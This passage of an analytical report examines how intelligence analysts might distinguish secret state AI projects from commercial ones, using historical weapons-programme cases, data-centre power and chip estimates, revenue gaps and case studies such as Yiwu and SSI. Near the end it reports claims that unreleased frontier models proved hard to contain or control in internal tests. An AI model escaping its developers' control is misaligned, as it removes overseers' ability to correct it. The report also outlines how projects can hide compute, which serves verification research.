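| One bomb, from natural uranium | about 5,000 units | about 20 months |
| One bomb, from reactor-grade uranium | about 1,400 units | about half a year |

This plant raised suspicion because it was too small for the civilian need, whereas in Iraq the imports were too large. Both comparisons worked because the analyst could quantify the civilian need.

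Iran, however, described Fordow as a reserve site that would keep enrichment going if someone attacked its main plant at Natanz. A reserve site doesn't have to fuel a reactor by itself, so 3,000 centrifuges, though too few to do that, fit this explanation much better. The fear of attack was also realistic, as the United States bombed Fordow in June 2025.

IAEA inspectors entered the site in October 2009 and established what was there within weeks of Iran declaring it. Iran's intentions for the site have remained in dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) suggest why such disputes can last. Drawing on work by the political scientist Vipin Narang, they describe states that "hedge" by building up the ability to make a weapon under the legal cover of a civilian programme while putting off the decision to make one. Until such a state decides,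 even a perfectly placed spy can't find out whether the plant will be used for weapons.

### How far the pattern holds

Comparing quantities with needs worked in Iraq and, with the caveat about reserve sites, at Fordow. It was much less useful against Biopreparat. The Soviet Union had nearly 300 million people and a real shortage of modern biotechnology, so no outsider could have said how much pharmaceutical capacity was too much. Plants kept on standby for a war also did not have to buy wartime quantities of raw materials in peacetime.

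An insider exposed Biopreparat. People with inside knowledge also supplied the hard evidence about the British bomb project, and Hussein Kamel's defection led to the last disclosures about Iraq's programme. Photographs could show the buildings in each of these places, but not what their owners meant to do inside them. Still, the rule that insiders expose disguised programmes is weaker than these cases suggest. Stalin had excellent human sources and didn't believe them. In Iraq, import records had already forced the main admission before Kamel left the country. Governments have never fully explained how they learned about Fordow, so outsiders can't tell how much they relied on spies.

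*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that nuclear inspectors at the IAEA also rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed others. The worst case was Iraq again, whose large secret nuclear programme was discovered only in 1991.

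### The disguises that held

All four cases are ones in which somebody found out. A worked example shows how far this can distort the lessons.

Suppose governments have run 20 disguised programmes (the figures here are invented). Eight involved a glaring mismatch between quantity and need, and outsiders exposed six of those. The other twelve had no such mismatch, and outsiders exposed only two. A historian looking at the eight exposed programmes would find a mismatch in six, or 75%, while the true share among all 20 is eight, or 40%. If 5% of honest projects show a similar mismatch by accident, the historian would calculate a likelihood ratio of 15 when the real one is 8.

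The error is more dangerous when the analyst finds no mismatch. In the historian's sample, 25% of disguised programmes and 95% of honest projects have no mismatch, a ratio of about 0.26. The true figures are 60% and 95%, a ratio of about 0.63. An analyst who learned from famous successes would therefore be far too reassured when a project shows no mismatch.

A successful nuclear programme is harder to hide for decades than a biological one, because it tends to end in an explosion that others can measure. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before the first test in August 1953. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, might have stayed secret if the Americans had not got a long-range detection system ready in time. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that Russia's three main military biological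 laboratories were still closed to outsiders and that there was no way of knowing whether they continued an offensive programme.

There are also few documented cases of peaceful projects that looked like weapons programmes. One dates from the same period as Biopreparat. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the army handed over some of its laboratories for cancer research. In August 1972, when the conversion had hardly begun, the Soviet health minister led a delegation around the buildings and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB meanwhile told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans still had a biological weapons programme. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officers probably knew better, but that the truth may not have reached the people making decisions.

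The FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept passing messages that a secret offensive programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not influence the decision to break the treaty. Even so, the messages exaggerated American weapons work and undercut Nixon's announcement, which was true and had meant giving up a real programme.

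### What carries over to AI

Comparing quantity with need is much less useful for AI compute. Iraq's hospitals needed only a small amount of growth medium, and UNSCOM knew how much. Civilian demand for compute is enormous and growing, and even the companies that build data centres are guessing at its future size. An analyst therefore can't say that a site like Abilene has far more compute than civilian users need.

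AI also has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Allison and Herzog note that monitoring has long focused on the production of bomb material because it needs large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, while a weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory. Analysts studying Fordow also knew how much enrichment work it takes to fuel a reactor or make a bomb. Nobody knows how many chip-hours it would take to build a superintelligence, and chips leave no residue showing whether they were used to build one or to answer customers' questions.

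In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and much of the research doesn't need many of them. He cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with computing capacity equal to fewer than eight H100 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so developers trying to reach the frontier have to test them at scale, which takes more compute and is easier to see.

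Baker is more hopeful about training runs that use thousands of specialised chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on such training would pose no worse problems than nuclear inspectors have already managed. He assumes that the owner has signed a treaty and lets inspectors in. A foreign intelligence service judging a rival's project usually has neither advantage, so its position is closer to that of the Americans assessing Biopreparat in the 1980s.

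Flyorov's method applies better to AI. He could draw conclusions from the journals because few people worked on fission and he knew who they were. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, a large group by 1940 standards but still small enough for an intelligence service to follow. The method has the same weakness, since AI companies have commercial reasons to stop publishing, just as wartime physicists had other work to do.

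Detection was also slow. UNSCOM needed about four years to disprove Iraq's cover story for Al Hakam, even with inspectors in the country, and Biopreparat ran for some eighteen years before Pasechnik defected. A government worried about a decisive lead in AI may have only months. Insiders are therefore more valuable, because one well-placed source can shorten the process more than another year of satellite images. Scher proposes secure channels for whistleblowers, financial rewards like those the US securities regulator pays, and asylum for their families. Such offers would also attract people with invented stories, so agencies would have to check each account against evidence the informant could not have arranged, as UNSCOM could check Iraq's explanations against the suppliers' records.

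## Comparing computing capacity with commercial demand

Civilian demand for AI compute is much harder to quantify than Iraq's need for growth medium was. Governments will still compare capacity with demand, since a vast data centre with no obvious customers may be the first thing they notice about a rival's project. They need to estimate how much power the site's computers can draw, how many chips that power would run, and whether the owner could plausibly earn enough to pay for the chips. Each estimate adds error, so the gap between capacity and demand has to be large before it counts as evidence.

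### Measuring the site

Epoch AI can work out a site's power from its cooling units because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Its model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the unit's type and size and from the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

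IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the power of the whole facility by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better information about a particular site.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, and its model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A calculation from the water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure. Most results agree less closely, with the model's estimates falling between 77% and 118% of the other estimates available for comparison. That range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch AI judges more broadly that 80% of its estimates of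 IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors than miscounting it. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 megawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

Documents help catch such mistakes. American owners need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and the permits list the generators' number and power. Owners often size the generators for the site's peak load, though less reliably at the largest AI sites. For Abilene, Epoch AI's six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

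The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tried similar methods on Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's xAI. The local utility had published the planned capacity of one substation, 150 megawatts. The study inferred that a second substation of about the same size would supply another 150 megawatts, and the utility's announcements confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300. The study is only partly an independent check on Epoch AI, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's directory.

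The same study shows why analysts shouldn't simply take the owner's word. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site at Ajman were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished the foundations. At Colossus the paperwork understated the number of gas turbines. The authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs that April showed 35.

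Many sites also remain unmeasured. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, up from the 15% that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported for November 2025. The range around the newer figure is 30 to 79%, so the directory could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Sites below 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss, but some larger buildings are also hard to spot, such as those built to Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips and have no obvious fans outside.

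Coverage of data centres is best in the United States, where local governments put permits online. An analyst in Beijing can therefore study Texas more easily than an analyst in Washington can study Xinjiang. Neither can count on learning who uses the machines, because AI developers rent compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a given data centre is often secret.

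### From megawatts to chips

Nvidia's standard server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and a site with 1,000 megawatts of IT power could run about 770,000 of them. Epoch AI adds 14% to the power per chip for networking and other equipment, which lowers the number to just under 700,000. Facility power at the sites Epoch AI tracks is 20 to 50% higher than IT power, so an analyst who mistakes facility power for IT power will overestimate the number of chips.

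Newer chips do far more work per watt, so Epoch AI converts each site's capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's computing speed. For example, when a third building began operating at one site in its directory in mid-2026, Epoch AI's estimate rose from 88,000 H100-equivalents on 158 megawatts to 199,000 on 237 megawatts. The new building added 111,000 H100-equivalents on 79 megawatts, about two and a half times as many per megawatt as the first two buildings.

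A 1,000-megawatt site could thus match the computing capacity of about 560,000 H100s with the older building's chips, or 1.4 million with the newer one's. Abilene's mix of chips would give about 1.24 million. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened. This is reasonable for Microsoft but not much use for an owner who buys through middlemen.

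A site's cost is easier to estimate than its computing speed. Epoch AI finds that the price per watt of AI chips has stayed almost flat from one generation to the next, so a site's power in megawatts gives a fair idea of its cost even if we don't know which chips it uses.

### What 1,000 megawatts would have to earn

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per 1,000 megawatts of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Converting this to a yearly cost requires further assumptions, and the ones below are illustrative.

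| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks | $26 billion, replaced after 5 years | $5.2 billion |
| Land, buildings and utilities | $12 billion, spread over 20 years | $0.6 billion |
| Electricity | 1,200 megawatts on average at $65 per megawatt-hour | $0.7 billion |
| Interest and return to investors | 8% of $38 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | | $0.5 billion |
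| Total | | $10.0 billion |

With Abilene's mix of chips, the site would have about 10.9 billion H100-equivalent hours to sell each year. If the owner sold all of them, it would break even at 92 cents an hour.

Few owners sell every hour. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that China's AI computing centres used about 30% of their capacity on average in 2026, and that Alibaba's chief executive said on an earnings call that hardly a chip in its cloud servers was idle. Suppose a successful owner sells 90% of its hours at an assumed price of $2 each, and an unsuccessful one sells 30% at an assumed $1. The first brings in $19.6 billion a year, nearly twice the cost of the site. The second brings in $3.3 billion, about a third of the cost of its site, even though its intent is just as commercial.

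Measurement errors can make that gap look wider. If the analyst overestimates the site's power by a factor of 1.4, the site will seem to cost more than four times what it earns. If the analyst also misses half the customers because their leases are secret, the apparent gap is almost ninefold. These mistakes will rarely coincide, so a fivefold gap is worth a closer look, and a tenfold gap is hard to explain by bad luck and measurement error alone.

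Growth in demand can close even a tenfold gap between a site's capacity and its current demand. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes a Tencent executive as saying that the rental of computing power was 62% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. If an owner's demand kept growing at that rate, it would fill a site with five times the capacity currently needed in a little over three years, and one with ten times the capacity in just under five.

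Servers quickly lose most of their value, so an owner betting on growth would do best to secure the land, buildings and power connection early and buy the chips as customers arrive. A site full of new chips but without customers is therefore harder to explain commercially than an empty building of the same size. Export controls make this indicator less reliable, because a Chinese company that expects to lose access to foreign chips has good reason to buy them before it needs them.

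Comparing computing capacity with revenue works better for a whole company than for a single site. OpenAI may train a model in Abilene, Texas, and earn money from it on servers elsewhere, so the revenue from Abilene alone means little. But a company-wide comparison makes a single suspicious site hard to spot. Even total revenue may understate what a company can afford, because investors will cover losses for years if they expect the shares to rise.

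### Sites that outgrow their customers

Companies now normally build AI computing capacity ahead of revenue. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. For the first time on record, all three spent more cash than they brought in. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, spends more than any of them but is privately held, so outsiders can't calculate its cash flow.

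Any fixed threshold for "too large" also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that Abilene will need more than 250 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. An analyst who had set the threshold that year at even a hundred times the largest machine in commercial use would now classify Abilene as strategic on size alone.

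Counting planned capacity as if it were already operating can also produce false positives. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has become one of the largest AI computing hubs in Asia. Its operating and planned capacity totaled about 12,500 megawatts in June 2026, roughly ten times the 1,200 megawatts or so that were online in 2025.

China's idle data centres are the most instructive false positives. In March 2025, news spread that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) and EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* both carried the figure, but both took it from a single MIT Technology Review article, which cited Chinese news outlets. EMARKETER also relayed a report that local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators had launched more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, of which just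 over 150 were operating.

Later figures are lower but broadly consistent with the earlier ones. 虎嗅网 cites a government research academy's estimate that China's AI computing centres offered about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 37%. About 430,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion hours. *How to Catch a GPU* attributes more than a million frontier AI chips to China, so the academy's estimate probably omits much of the capacity that big companies run for their own use. At one park in western China, a new hall built for 100,000 Chinese-made chips had less than a fifth of its racks filled.

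Local governments kept building computing centres anyway, for two reasons according to 虎嗅网. Beijing wants China to control its own computing power, which is a goal about capability, and local officials need achievements they can count and report to their superiors. A computing centre gives them an investment total, a number of racks and an opening ceremony, and they are not penalised if the racks stay empty. One county in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre. Chen (2026) reported in *Backlash vs boom* that towns and counties were still competing for data centres in July 2026 and winning investment ahead of some major cities.

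These centres don't fit either the strategic or the commercial category well. The national policy behind them has a strategic aim, but a half-empty hall in a poor county gives the state no military or geopolitical advantage, and it doesn't make money either. An analyst also needs to consider a third explanation, that local officials wanted a building. Without it, the analyst will misclassify such sites, usually as strategic, because a site that loses money year after year looks as though somebody must have another reason for keeping it.

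China can have idle machines and still lack the compute it needs. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced capacity alongside unused lower-grade capacity, which suffers from incompatible software and poor scheduling. At a conference in November 2026, Yicai Global reports, the manager of a Shanghai network company said that training needs large clusters while serving users needs small ones, that demand is concentrated at peak hours, and that the places with cheap power lack customers. A national total doesn't show these mismatches, and it may also be unreliable, since published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. They put the capacity at just over 24,000 megawatts, and they sell the data behind that estimate.

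Whether the machines are running matters more than whether anyone is paying for them. A government that had built a data centre for a secret project would presumably use it, while a speculator's chips stand idle until a customer turns up. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of strategic projects and 15% of commercial ones look at least five times too large for their customers. That gap alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose further that nine in ten of those strategic sites run at close to full power, but only two in ten of the commercial ones do. The two facts together then look like this, starting from a base rate of 2%:

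| Fivefold gap and ... | Strategic projects | Commercial projects | Likelihood ratio | Probability of strategic intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| machines running | 27% | 3% | 9 | 15.5% |
| machines idle | 3% | 12% | 0.25 | 0.5% |

So the same excess capacity can make a project more or less suspicious. The "two in ten" is the weakest number, because a company training its next model also runs its chips at full capacity without selling any computing time. If half of the oversized commercial sites were doing this, the ratio for running machines would fall from 9 to 3.6.

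Ordinary satellite photographs are poor at showing whether a finished site is running. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests using thermal infrared images, which pick up heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but leaves testing them to future research. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details as small as 3.5 metres, which should be enough to tell a hot data hall from a cold one.

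### The desert compound at Yiwu

In July 2025 Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions* described a case that is still hard to classify as strategic or commercial. Investment approvals, tenders and company filings showed that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres across the country's western deserts. Most were to go into a single compound at Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang. The United States, fearing military use, had banned the sale of such chips to China without a licence, and it had granted no licences for these. The documents didn't explain where the chips would come from.

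The plan's size is very weak evidence of its purpose, because the planned capacity did not exceed civilian demand. If all 115,000 chips were H100s, they would need about 150 megawatts and provide roughly a ninth of the compute that Abilene now has. A Chinese technology company could easily use that much. ByteDance alone planned to invest at least 300 billion yuan, about $44 billion, in 2026, which at Epoch AI's prices would pay for more than seven such clusters.

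The choice of chips and the silence around them raised suspicions of military use, but both have explanations unrelated to the army. A company smuggling chips to train a chatbot would hide its suppliers as carefully as a weapons laboratory would. Eight operators at Yiwu ignored or refused Bloomberg's interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled, but Xinjiang's authorities are wary of all foreign reporters because of the allegations about their treatment of the Uyghurs.

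Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned Nvidia chips or could do so. People familiar with American investigations said they believed some banned chips were in China, but they knew of no smuggling network capable of bringing that many to one place.

Chinese reports since then suggest a much smaller operation. Yu (于), a reporter for the *Xinjiang Daily*, gives official figures for Yiwu at the end of January 2026. Seventeen computing firms had moved in, with 7,500 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) in use and another 14,500 being connected. The main building's plans allowed for more than 60,000. If the officials counted in the 16-bit format that is usual in China, an H100 provides about one petaflop, so the working machines would match about 7,500 H100s and draw about 10 megawatts. That is less than a tenth of the total projected in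 the 2025 documents for all the desert sites.

Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) describes hundreds of servers in one room of the same building. At eight chips per server, that would be a few thousand chips, which roughly matches the official count. The article also reports that green power in Xinjiang costs about a third of what industrial users pay on the coast, which is a good commercial reason for the location. A local official said that three clients were competing for one firm's capacity, and complained that the equipment had arrived before the people who could run it.

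Chongqing's municipal government said in June 2026 that it would support companies that help build computing bases in Xinjiang on market terms and send the computing power to the city. Hami, the prefecture that includes Yiwu, is too far from Chongqing for tasks that need an instant response, such as guiding driverless cars, but model training doesn't need one.

All of these accounts come from the Chinese state, which would publish much the same story about a strategic project with a commercial front. Some of the commercial work could also serve strategic ends. Xinhua says that a computing centre in Xinjiang will process satellite images to monitor oil pipelines and wheat fields in Kazakhstan. Software that can detect a slight bend in a pipeline from satellite images has obvious uses in military reconnaissance.

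The size of the Yiwu site alone does little to distinguish strategic from commercial aims, since the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A confirmed delivery of tens of thousands of banned chips to one compound would be more informative, because it would be hard to organise without officials' help. But it would mainly be evidence that the state was involved, and a government can help its companies break an American embargo for purely economic reasons.

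### Strategic work on ordinary premises

A project can also have strategic intent without showing any excess capacity, most simply by renting what it uses. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the data centre capacity delivered in China and rents nearly all of it, so one of the world's largest users of compute hardly appears among data centre owners. Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud companies. American rules have not forbidden this because the chips never enter China, although 虎嗅网 says the loophole is narrowing.

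An army or an intelligence agency could rent computing capacity through a company in the same way. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, but there would be a contract and regular payments, and the provider's engineers may wonder what the customer is doing. The provider could also switch the machines off. A government would probably accept that risk with a domestic provider but hesitate to accept it with a foreign one.

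Sharing a site with commercial customers hides a secret project just as well. At a 1,000-megawatt campus with 1.24 million H100-equivalents, a secret project using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would take up about 8% of capacity. The uncertainty in the estimate of the site's power is several times larger. The other 92% of capacity would serve paying customers, so comparing capacity with revenue would show nothing unusual.

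The owner could also spread the work over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many separate data centres train one model together over a network. They give the example of a site with 5,000 chips. Such a site would need about 6.5 megawatts, and twenty of them would hold 100,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four misses are limited evidence, but small sites are harder to tell apart from other buildings because they use the same kind of chillers as hotels and supermarkets.

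For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could now trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it doesn't limit a project that rents chips from a known owner, because the records would list those chips under the owner's name.

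More efficient training reduces the computing capacity a project needs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American models of the time. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model, V3, and reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That many chips draw less than 3 megawatts. The chip-hours figure excludes earlier experiments, which use much of a developer's compute, but the final run would have fitted in a building too ordinary to attract attention in satellite images.

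Developers used the gains in efficiency to build more capable models and serve more people, and their demand for compute kept rising. Many people had concluded that AI would need far less hardware, and TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* listed DeepSeek among the reasons for the weak demand of early 2025. By September 2026, however, Chinese companies wanted at least 4.2 million domestic AI chips a year, and 虎嗅网 puts the output of China's leading chipmaker at about 2.6 million. Chinese developers were renting computing capacity abroad, partly because the first phase of training needs very reliable chips and Chinese chips were not yet reliable enough. In July a White House official accused Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, of obtaining some of Nvidia's newest servers.

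How useful computing capacity is as an indicator depends on the kind of strategic project. A state that seeks a lasting lead has to stay ahead of companies that are also expanding, so it still needs enormous computing capacity, even if it rents some of it. A state that wants a model for one fixed purpose, such as sorting intercepted messages, needs less each year. Suppose that training such a model takes 130 megawatts today and that better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. Training would take 43 megawatts next year, 14 the year after and about 5 in the third year, which is below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Capacity will be a useful indicator of such projects for only a few more years.

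### Rating the indicator

Large sites are easy to observe and hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that a big data centre needs massive chillers. To conceal one, an owner would have to bury it, disguise it or break it up, which would cause delays and reduce efficiency. *How to Catch a GPU* says that a determined state might still hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that the upper end of that range would be difficult.

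Exaggerating a site's size costs less but is still expensive, because the buildings, land and utilities make up about a third of the price. A government that wanted to look stronger than it was could build the shell and install the cooling equipment but leave out the chips. A thermal image would expose this, as would the absence of matching chip purchases. China's local governments have created much the same appearance without trying to deceive foreigners.

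A data centre's purpose is easy to disguise. The same buildings, chips and cooling equipment can serve a ministry or a photo-editing app, so the owner needs only a plausible tenant. Renting out most of the machines would be stronger evidence of commercial intent, but outsiders rarely see the leases.

The likelihood ratio should therefore be close to 1 for size alone, and also for any gap between capacity and demand of less than about fivefold, since a genuinely commercial owner in this business can lose two-thirds of its yearly spending. A tenfold gap might justify a ratio of 3 or 4 if the chips are installed and running, the owner has had a couple of years to find customers, and the analyst has checked for secret tenants. At a base rate of 2%, that would raise the probability of strategic intent to between 6 and 8%. A match between capacity and sales is even weaker evidence, because almost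 every commercial project wants one and a strategic project can get one by renting a few floors.

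## Checking for products, customers and publications

It is usually easier to find out whether a project sells anything than whether its chips match civilian demand. An analyst can look for released models, prices, paying users and sales staff, and can check some of this by becoming a customer. Companies with outside investors have to tell those investors how they expect to make money. Research papers and open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run, show what a developer's staff are working on, or at least what they are willing to share.

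A released model shows that the developer can build one, and outsiders can measure how good it is. A price list shows that the developer wants to sell it. Payments from customers with no ties to the developer or its government show that the product is worth buying, and they are much harder to fake. A developer that gives away the weights of its best model is probably not seeking a lasting lead, because rivals can run the model too, but outsiders can't tell whether it has kept a better one.

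### Why a large project may have little to sell

A project with many chips and few customers may not have finished its product yet. It may instead have decided to sell nothing until it reaches some distant goal, or it may keep a small product on the market to draw attention away from other work.

A company with an unfinished product normally prepares to sell it by hiring salespeople, letting a few customers try early versions and giving its investors a launch date. A company that has chosen not to sell does none of this, so from outside it looks much more like a state laboratory. The best evidence of its purpose is who pays for it and what they expect in return. If a product is a cover, the most likely sign is that its owner neglects it, giving it few chips and few of the best staff and seeming not to mind when it fails to grow.

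### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI announced that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressures. Hetzner (2024) noted in Fortune that it was unclear how the founders would earn their investors a return.

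According to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, SSI still raised $1 billion from investors in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion. Nvidia invested in July 2026 without disclosing the sum, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion, which would bring the total to about $8 billion. Nobody has published a newer valuation than $32 billion.

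FutureSearch (2026) found that SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months to 14 November 2026, and estimated a 5% chance of any release or announcement before the end of the year. SSI has about 50 employees and has raised roughly $160 million per employee.

A foreign analyst working from a checklist would find SSI alarming. NVIDIA (2026) describes SSI's research as "closely guarded" and says the new partnership will increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. SSI also wants to build superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues fear could give one state a strategic monopoly.

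SSI's funding suggests a more ordinary, commercial explanation. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, investment firms that depend on returns. In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy the company, and a government laboratory would be unlikely to attract such a bid. SSI refused, and Gross left to join Meta. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, which a state sponsor would have less reason to do.

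Nvidia's investment in SSI is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Nvidia did see the secret research before risking its money, but Globes expects SSI to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's chips. In that case, Nvidia was risking much less than $5 billion.

This evidence doesn't show what Sutskever himself wants. He may care more about safe superintelligence than about profit, in which case neither "strategic" nor "commercial" describes him well. But private investors and a founder with one distant goal are enough to explain why SSI has no product, without any state involvement.

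Public information about such a secretive company is also unreliable. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said that SSI's first model was about to appear. Globes relayed claims that SSI had already launched it secretly, along with a Toronto researcher's enthusiastic account of an anonymous company's model. No launch followed. FutureSearch also found an automatically generated web page that listed SSI's revenue as $1.2 million. An analyst who collected such claims automatically could have recorded that SSI had a product and paying customers when it had neither.

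FutureSearch counts SSI among the "neolabs", billion-dollar start-ups founded by researchers who left the big AI companies. The invented ratio of 6 used earlier for a missing product assumed that only 10% of commercial projects lacked one. If the analyst compared SSI with neolabs instead, and half of those had nothing on sale, the ratio would fall to 1.2, which would raise a 2% probability of strategic intent to only 2.4%.

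The project's age matters too. Most young research companies have nothing to sell after six months, but venture capital funds usually have to return their investors' money within about ten years. If a project still had no product after that long, most private backers would have stopped funding it, so it would be worth checking who was still paying.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

A company can have a popular product and still keep its strongest models unreleased. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests,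 the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control.

Staff were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

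A large gap between a developer's internal and public models no longer suggests a non-commercial purpose, because such a gap is now normal at two of the leading commercial companies. It might once have done so, on the reasoning that a commercial developer sells its best model as soon as it can. If, to use invented figures, 90% of strategic projects and 80% of leading commercial developers have a large gap, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which is too small to matter.

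If the companies did keep their future models internal, an analyst in Beijing would see American developers stop selling their strongest systems but continue buying chips. A secret state programme could look much the same. "Too unsafe to release" would also be a convenient excuse for such a programme, since outsiders can't test an unreleased model.

Mills's sources provide one clue that suggests a commercial purpose. Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and people on a strategic project would probably worry about something else. The companies had no wish to see this complaint in print, so it is unlikely to be publicity.

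An analyst learns more by asking who benefits from an internal model than by asking whether one exists. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, so some results from internal models do become public. Some people in the debate would keep the strongest models inside the companies but give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. An analyst could look for those products' customers. An internal model whose only outside users worked for a defence ministry would be much stronger evidence of strategic intent.

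### When the product is real

A working product can also make an analyst too confident that a project is commercial. Its revenue may pay for strategic work, or the existing business may give the owner a plausible reason to buy chips and hire researchers for that work.

A front built from scratch is cheap by the standards of frontier AI. At the earlier estimate of $10 billion a year for a 1,000-megawatt site, a three-month training run using the whole site would cost about $2.5 billion. A front that employed 150 people at $300,000 each and served its users with 1% of the site's chips would cost $145 million a year, about 6% of the cost of the training run, before counting any income from sales. As the earlier example of product fronts showed, once such fronts are common, the existence of a product hardly lowers the probability of strategic intent.

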